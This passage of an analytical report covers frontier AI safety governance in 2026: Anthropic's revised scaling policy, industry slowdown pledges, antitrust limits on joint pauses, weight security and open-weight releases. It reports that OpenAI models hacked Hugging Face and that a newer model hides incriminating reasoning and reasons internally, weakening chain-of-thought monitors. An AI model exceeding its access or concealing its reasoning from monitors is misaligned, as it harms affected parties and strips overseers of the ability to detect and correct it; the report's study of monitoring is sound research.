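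Developers have strengthened some practices. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited it with extending its framework to models that manipulate people and to models used only inside the company. They also found that Meta was doing more internal and outside testing, and that OpenAI tested for a particularly broad range of dangers. OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk without definitive evidence was cautious, regardless of whether the safeguards that followed were adequate.

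Anthropic was the only company to publish marked-up copies of its revised framework showing every change in wording. It has done this for five revisions since May 2025, with little burden on itself. It did not publish one for version 3.0 in February 2026, its largest revision, in which it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It explained that decision at length, but 58 of the revision's 86 changes were not clear from its account.

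## Why were promises to pause weakened, and can agreements among rivals replace them?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework implied that the company would stop work on a dangerous model it could not make safe. Version 3.0 removed that promise because Anthropic thought that pausing would do little good if its rivals carried on. By September, the leaders of the four biggest American AI developers were calling for a slower pace, but they had not agreed how to slow down or by how much.

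### The original promise and its exception

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set "if-then" rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

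If a model reached the next level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. It described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the promise had an exception from the start. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, even if no catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

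Anthropic also loosened smaller rules, which it lists at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have tests for the next level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from a trick that let many users past the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but a company about to apply a standard has an obvious reason to make it easier to meet. Other changes tightened the policy, such as a threshold added in 2024 for models that could greatly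 speed up AI research.

### What version 3.0 removed and kept

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards (ASL-3) | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Pausing when safeguards aren't ready | Promised, with an exception for careless rivals | Promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
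| Protecting weights from foreign governments | Required for future models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| A written case that AI research models are safe | Required once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Recommended to the whole industry, at a higher level of ability |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | Required every three to six months |
| Plans for future safety work | Broad standards for higher levels, largely undefined | Detailed public goals, not binding |

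Anthropic's unconditional promises on safeguards mostly cover what it was already doing. ASL-3 includes filters that block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, rewards for outsiders who find ways to get past them, and controls against theft. Anthropic promised to keep these protections at least as strong as they were.

Anthropic's recommendations to the industry go much further. If a model could help a team of experts create new biological weapons, it says, the developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal the model or defeat its safeguards. Anthropic thinks this would probably take something like Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights from government hackers.

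Anthropic also raised the threshold for models that can do AI research. Previously, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that the risks were acceptable. The threshold is now a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A model could presumably replace many junior researchers without reaching the new threshold.

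Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped promises to build stronger ones, as we would expect if sunk costs mattered. But cost may not be the whole explanation. RAND describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible" and thinks developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic therefore could not have kept a promise to reach that level alone, whatever its budget.

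The new risk reports cover the models Anthropic sells and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must also state in them whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed information that they would need to judge the risk. So in most cases, the public still depends on what Anthropic reports about itself.

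### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on what developers do collectively. It says that if one paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise before it had to choose whether to keep it.

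When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it also described how its original plan had failed. It had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

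Meanwhile the US government had become more interested in competing with other countries than in regulating AI. This weakened one of Anthropic's reasons for promising to pause. Pausing could be worth a large loss of sales if it might lead to regulation of the whole industry, but it would mostly help competitors if governments ignored it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, added that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a danger. If a pause would cost a company $1 billion, the company stands to save that much by interpreting an ambiguous test as reassuring. Removing the automatic pause makes it easier to be honest about the risk, but also to go ahead despite it.

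The old rule did not always have this effect. Anthropic reports that it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the ASL-3 safeguards turned out to be affordable. The temptation would have been stronger at higher levels, where the safeguards would cost far more or might not exist.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but argue that Anthropic should therefore have pushed harder for regulation. They also think a pause would have been a more credible warning than a risk report, because a company gives up sales when it pauses a dangerous model, whereas it can publish a report and keep selling.

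### Did people rely on the promise?

Some critics said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to break them. They objected that people had trusted Anthropic, and even made career decisions, on that understanding. Defenders replied that Anthropic had always expected to revise the policy, that Karnofsky had publicly recommended escape clauses, and that few critics had given details of who promised what to whom.

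The exception in the old policy is only a partial defence. To use it, Anthropic would have had to decide that a particular competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It had also promised to take the matter to the government. Anthropic avoided both steps by rewriting the policy. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct that impression.

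The dispute is partly about whether a company can bind itself with a document it can rewrite. Changes to Anthropic's policy need its board's approval, and the company must publish them by the date they take effect. These rules make a rewrite slower and more embarrassing, but nobody outside the company can block it.

Williams and Freund were negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would give it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and report more openly. They preferred the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

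But a promise to pause can be useful even if the company never pauses. Anthropic says the old policy made safeguards a condition of launching a model, which pushed staff to develop better filters for weapons requests. The company hopes its published goals will create similar pressure. They may, since missing a public goal is embarrassing, but a team that misses one can still launch its model.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adopting the new reports. Some developers, including xAI, weakened commitments later in 2026, but there is no evidence that xAI did so because of Anthropic.

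### Promises that depend on rivals

In place of the general promise to pause, Anthropic made three conditional commitments:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
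- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means meeting the same very high threshold for speeding up research. Even above that threshold, the first two promises may rarely apply. American developers are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. The second promise applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it. If several developers are close together and one of them takes little care, which is fairly likely, neither promise requires a delay. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

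Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, other leading developers had made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended some measures to the whole industry and said the company's own use of them would depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic later made a very similar division between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

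Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model could count as less dangerous if a competitor's product already gave the same help.

Conditions like these can spread weak safeguards as well as strong ones. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 10 out of 10, and one cuts its own to 4. A rival that has promised only to remain safer than the worst developer can then drop to 5. OpenAI's promise to check the effect on overall risk should prevent a fall that large, but OpenAI does the checking itself. Anthropic's three commitments can only raise its standards, since none permits it to go below ASL-3.

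### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's institute for studying the effects of AI published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems designing their own successors. The institute expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, contrasts this with a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked all developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

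Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. At frontier developers, 1,224 employees signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

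Public alarm grew in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he argued that AI had begun to improve drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

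Within nine hours, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the general idea. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and politicians had noticed that they could win votes by being tough on AI. If the companies acted mainly out of fear of regulation, their enthusiasm could fade once they no longer expect it.

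A company gives up almost nothing by supporting a slowdown in a post. OpenAI gave up more when it ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, which Altman said was because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November. The political communication scholar David Karpf had cited that plan in September as a sign of the company's priorities. David Sacks, a former Trump official who thought a slowdown would help China, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, it would show they only wanted to shape regulation in their favour.

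On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia took part in the meeting, and that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

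The accord may still improve the information available about developers, because an outside auditor can see things that customers can't. Amodei notes that it also encouraged the rest of the industry to accept arrangements similar to his embedded evaluators. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the companies' joint commitment with the White House as a path towards self-regulation, though one that left questions open. But an accord on audits doesn't commit companies to slowing down, so a company could pass every audit of its controls and still develop AI as fast as it can.

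On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Like the White House accord, the Paris Call does not require anyone to delay a model.

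### A six-week delay

The clearest case of restraint came from one company acting alone. On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

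Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that when forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay, it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The forecasters thought this was a slight underestimate.

Both could be right, because they measure different things. Six weeks may be a large share of Anthropic's lead and therefore a serious loss for the company. The public gains much less time because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The forecast also doesn't measure the direct benefit of better security. If the six weeks prevent someone from stealing the weights, they could be worth far more than the 2 or 3 days gained.

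Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The forecasters expect a larger effect from this, provided that the company keeps it up while AI increasingly automates AI research:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
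|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each frontier model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and the second row is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The waiting period has a larger effect than the longer training delay because it applies again with each new model. This repetition also makes it harder to sustain, because Anthropic gives up more by leaving a new model unused for two weeks when that model is better at research.

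The delay complicates the criticism of version 3.0, because a company can evidently show restraint that it hasn't promised. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, and less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic postponed a profitable project though no rule required it to. But public alarm was still high and calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington, so we can't infer from the decision what Anthropic would do if the pressure eased.

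### What would make an agreement hold?

Outsiders could not easily confirm even Anthropic's own pause. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the news on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether the company had simply finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a serious deception. Employees are a useful check, but a competitor deciding whether to pause for six weeks itself would want a more dependable one.

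Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to check whether a developer is following its safety commitments during training as well as before release. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. If they can see what a company is training, they could also confirm to its rivals that the company has stopped, which neither a published framework nor a system card can do.

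Somebody must also be willing to punish a company that breaks the agreement. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can report a violation and hope that customers, employees or politicians react. The nuclear industry's inspectors were in a stronger position because a regulator backed them.

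Amodei relies more on competition for reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He reports that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few recruits had done this. Such feedback could well persuade a rival to publish more research or invite more testing, but it is less likely to persuade one to give up months of sales. Many researchers also want to work for whichever company has the best model.

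An agreement also becomes more fragile as more companies join. In the earlier example of two developers, each did best by being careful if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Suppose one careless rival is enough to ruin the agreement, and each company is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the rest. In a group of four, the chance that a company's three rivals all comply is 73%, so it stays. If the group grows to six, the chance that all five rivals comply falls to 59%, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so the company leaves. In practice, companies influence one another, which could make the agreement more or less stable.

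Leaving a developer out of an agreement can be just as damaging. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers will overtake them. He says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. By his estimates, American companies could not safely gain all of that time without some agreement with China.

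Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so he puts much more weight on an international deal. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed, the project would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research needs, which nobody can yet measure.

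ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the most feasible international agreement is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Compliance would be harder to verify than it was for missiles, however, because a company can run AI research inside an ordinary data centre, whereas a government can count missile silos from a satellite.

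### The antitrust problem

Even if developers wanted to pause together, agreeing to do so might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically treat some kinds as illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause has that form, since the companies would agree to stop developing and selling products.

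Felstead explains how the legal risk depends on the design, using a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and the others are told, so that they can pause work on similar models too. They investigate the danger and resume once they have met agreed safety standards.

Companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, because they have made no agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor fall in between. They are easier to defend than a formal contract to pause, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. To make a pause dependable, companies need to notify one another, verify compliance and punish cheating, but each of these makes it easier to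 prove in court that they had an illegal agreement.

Agreeing to pause for safety's sake may not protect rivals from antitrust law. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead sees some merit in treating AI differently, because catastrophic risks fall largely on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation and triple damages, which means the companies could owe $300 million if a court found that customers had lost $100 million.

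On 18 September, six days after the leaders endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers treated the leaders' public support for a slowdown as evidence of an illegal agreement. This is only an allegation, and similar opinions do not by themselves amount to an agreement. But the lawsuit gives companies a reason to be vaguer about what they would do if others slowed down, which rivals need to know before they can cooperate.

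Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They have reason to be suspicious, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from competition and keep prices high. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, and that is true of much of the work. A developer can delay its own model, give evaluators access or publish a safety method without a competitor's agreement, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for not doing so.

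Uncertainty about antitrust law may discourage even modest joint action by AI developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when this would clearly benefit the public. Regulators could reduce that fear by explaining which arrangements they would judge on their merits. By June 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

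Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Congress could avoid most of the problem by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. In June, Felstead considered this the cleanest solution and the least likely to happen soon. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing that the government be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

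## Do safety benefits last when they are by-products of other choices?

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, anyone could compare the old policy with the new one. Other safety benefits can disappear without leaving such a record, because no developer ever promised them. They are by-products of choices that companies make mainly for other reasons, such as performance or secrecy.

Suppose a shop leaves its lights on all night to deter burglars, which also makes the street safer for pedestrians. The owner may switch the lights off after ceasing to worry about burglars, or may still be worried but install an alarm instead. A safety benefit that is a by-product can therefore disappear even if a company's private incentive is as strong as before, because the company has found another way to get what it wants.

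### Why models write readable reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them to do this because it improves their answers to hard questions. People or a second AI model can also check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, report that misbehaving models often state their intentions openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

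A standard model runs each word through a fixed number of layers of calculation. Results pass from earlier layers to later ones and return to the earlier ones only through the text the model has written. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results, much as most people need paper for long division. People can usually read this written reasoning because the model learned to write from human text. If developers reward only the final answer, training also puts little pressure on the reasoning to look innocent.

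A monitor will still miss some things, because a model may write down harmless steps and do the rest of its reasoning internally, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because ordinary improvements to AI models could end it. Reasoning text uses computing power, so a developer may train a model to write less of it. If customers can see the text, the company has legal and reputational reasons to make it look respectable, which may stop it from reflecting how the model reached its answer. Even without such training, a large increase in training that rewards correct results could make models' reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Developers could also build models that reason at length internally without writing it down.

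### From "fairly monitorable" to a substantial decline

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the monitor can see. In some tests, researchers change a task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's answer. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it flags by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

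OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable". Monitoring a model's reasoning was much more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers, and models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. Two of OpenAI's large training runs did not materially reduce monitorability, though the company warned that much larger runs might.

OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. It called the extra cost a "monitorability tax". Suppose the large model answers a question for 10 cents and the small one gives almost as good an answer for 14. The developer will use the small model only if easier monitoring is worth at least 4 cents to the developer itself, however much it is worth to everyone else.

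Less than nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites media reports that Astra's architecture lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Davies and Bearman also note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible.

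OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra generally behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading the models' reasoning, some of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

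The decline will probably continue. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as OpenAI trains more intelligent ones. One cause is better prediction of text, which developers try to improve in the first stage of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models that predict text better can also do more work without writing out their reasoning. If so, a developer can reduce this safety benefit just by making a better model.

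OpenAI didn't break a promise by releasing Astra. It calls preserving readable reasoning "a core goal of the research program", but it can still release a model that falls short of that goal. Its original private incentive didn't weaken either. OpenAI wants good answers as much as ever, but its models now need less writing to produce them.

Readable reasoning also protects people only if someone monitors it. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's monitoring system would, by the company's own account, probably have caught the models that hacked Hugging Face, but it wasn't running at the time. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. So even while the text is a free by-product, monitoring it is an ongoing practice that the developer could cut.

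### Weak norms and partial disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (January 2026) proposed four norms: AI developers should publish tests of monitorability, avoid training reasoning to "look nice", prefer architectures that need written reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature.

The norms on training and architecture apply only "all else equal". If two architectures are equally good, a developer should choose the one that needs written reasoning. But developers usually adopt a new architecture because it is better or cheaper, so all else is rarely equal. The Forum suggests that a developer might reject a slight gain in capability that would make reasoning much harder to read, but it doesn't say how large a gain to give up. It also allows other considerations to override its recommendations, so it would be hard to show that any company had violated these norms.

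Davies and Bearman propose that developers at least report what is happening to monitorability. They considered 21 possible measures and chose five, then compared them with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three companies got the same marks:

| Measure | What it would tell outsiders | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs to write out complex reasoning | Partial |
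| Naturalness | Whether people can read the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much reading the reasoning adds to watching the model's actions | Full |

Companies with identical marks aren't necessarily comparable, because each uses its own tests and definitions. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the tests without the raw reasoning. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold it, because a competitor could use it to train its own model, which is known as distillation. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. METR, the evaluation organisation, has already received raw reasoning from several developers under agreed terms.

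Publishing the reasoning could backfire by giving companies an incentive to clean it up. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend public disclosure. The safest arrangement may be to let a few independent evaluators read the reasoning and show customers only a summary.

Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will make a decline embarrassing and assure each developer that its competitors are also preserving readable reasoning. Astra is a discouraging test of the first idea. OpenAI's disclosure drew considerable criticism, but the company published it on the day it released the model, so the embarrassment could at best influence the next model.

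Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability they lose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. This training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. If it also works on the largest models, developers could preserve the benefit on purpose, but they would have to pay for the training and accept any loss of performance.

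In April, OpenAI also released most of the datasets from its monitorability tests, along with code for calculating the scores (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

### Whose losses does security prevent?

Keeping model weights secret protects the public as well as the developer's revenue. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for open models but acknowledges that a company that keeps its weights secret can watch for malicious use, stop people from retraining the model to unlock dangerous abilities, and cut off users it doesn't trust.

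The developer's interest in security is smaller than the public's. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in sales and do $9 billion of harm to others, and a $50 million security upgrade would lower the chance of theft by 2 percentage points. The upgrade would save the developer an expected $20 million, so it isn't worth buying for the developer, even though it would save society as a whole an expected $200 million.

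Developers and the public may worry about different thieves. A competitor that uses stolen weights to sell a cheaper service could ruin the developer. A criminal gang that uses them to attack hospitals may not take any of the developer's customers, although lawsuits and bad publicity give the developer some reason to care. The gap between the developer's interests and the public's is probably widest for government hackers, because protection against them is extremely expensive. Anthropic now recommends such protection to the whole industry rather than promising it itself.

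Still, security can improve as models become more dangerous. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and began encrypting saved copies. Those measures protect a valuable product as well as the public, so they don't show how much OpenAI would spend for safety alone.

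Secrecy also has a downside for safety, because a developer that guards its weights for fear of copying is reluctant to show outsiders the model's raw reasoning and architecture for the same reason. Guarding weights also doesn't fully stop competitors from copying a model's abilities, since they can learn from its answers, a practice called distillation. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distillation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends the practice, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

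### Could better security encourage a race?

If a country can quickly steal its rival's model weights, winning a race to build very powerful AI brings only a brief lead, so losing isn't so bad. Better security makes the lead last longer. Suppose the country ahead gains 10 points for each month of its lead and the other loses 10. If spies steal the weights after two months, the winner gains 20 and the loser loses 20, so each country is 40 points better off winning than losing. If the weights stay safe for a year, the difference is 240. Better security therefore gives both countries a stronger reason to hurry, and perhaps to skip safety work.

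But a lasting lead also gives a developer time to be careful. If it expects thieves to copy its model within weeks, slowing down for safety risks letting them overtake it. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model when no competitor is close would rarely apply if competitors could steal its work. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. In any case, the possibility of a faster race is a poor reason to leave weights unprotected, because criminals could steal them too.

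### Meta's changing policy

Meta used to let anyone download its leading Llama models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg's main stated reason was to gain market share and build an ecosystem around Meta. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta released its most advanced models this way in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

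Later that year, Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed, citing "novel safety concerns". In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called for fewer American barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released the more powerful Muse Spark 1.3 in September but would not say whether it would open the weights.

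On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. But *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源* (Sina, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the model was less capable than one Meta had unveiled earlier that week and kept closed.

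Safety may have influenced these decisions, but they also fit the economics of open release. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs. They conclude that companies open their models mainly for later gains, such as learning from what outside developers build with them. They infer the size of those gains by assuming that companies chose the most profitable degree of openness, so the estimate could also reflect other motives, such as influence over policy. They also cite Habibi (2025), which found that the incentive to open a model may decline as its quality approaches the frontier.

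OpenAI has followed the same pattern. In August 2025 it released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in half a decade, two days before GPT-5, a more capable closed model. This pattern happens to benefit the public, because companies most want to keep their most capable models closed, and those are often the most dangerous.

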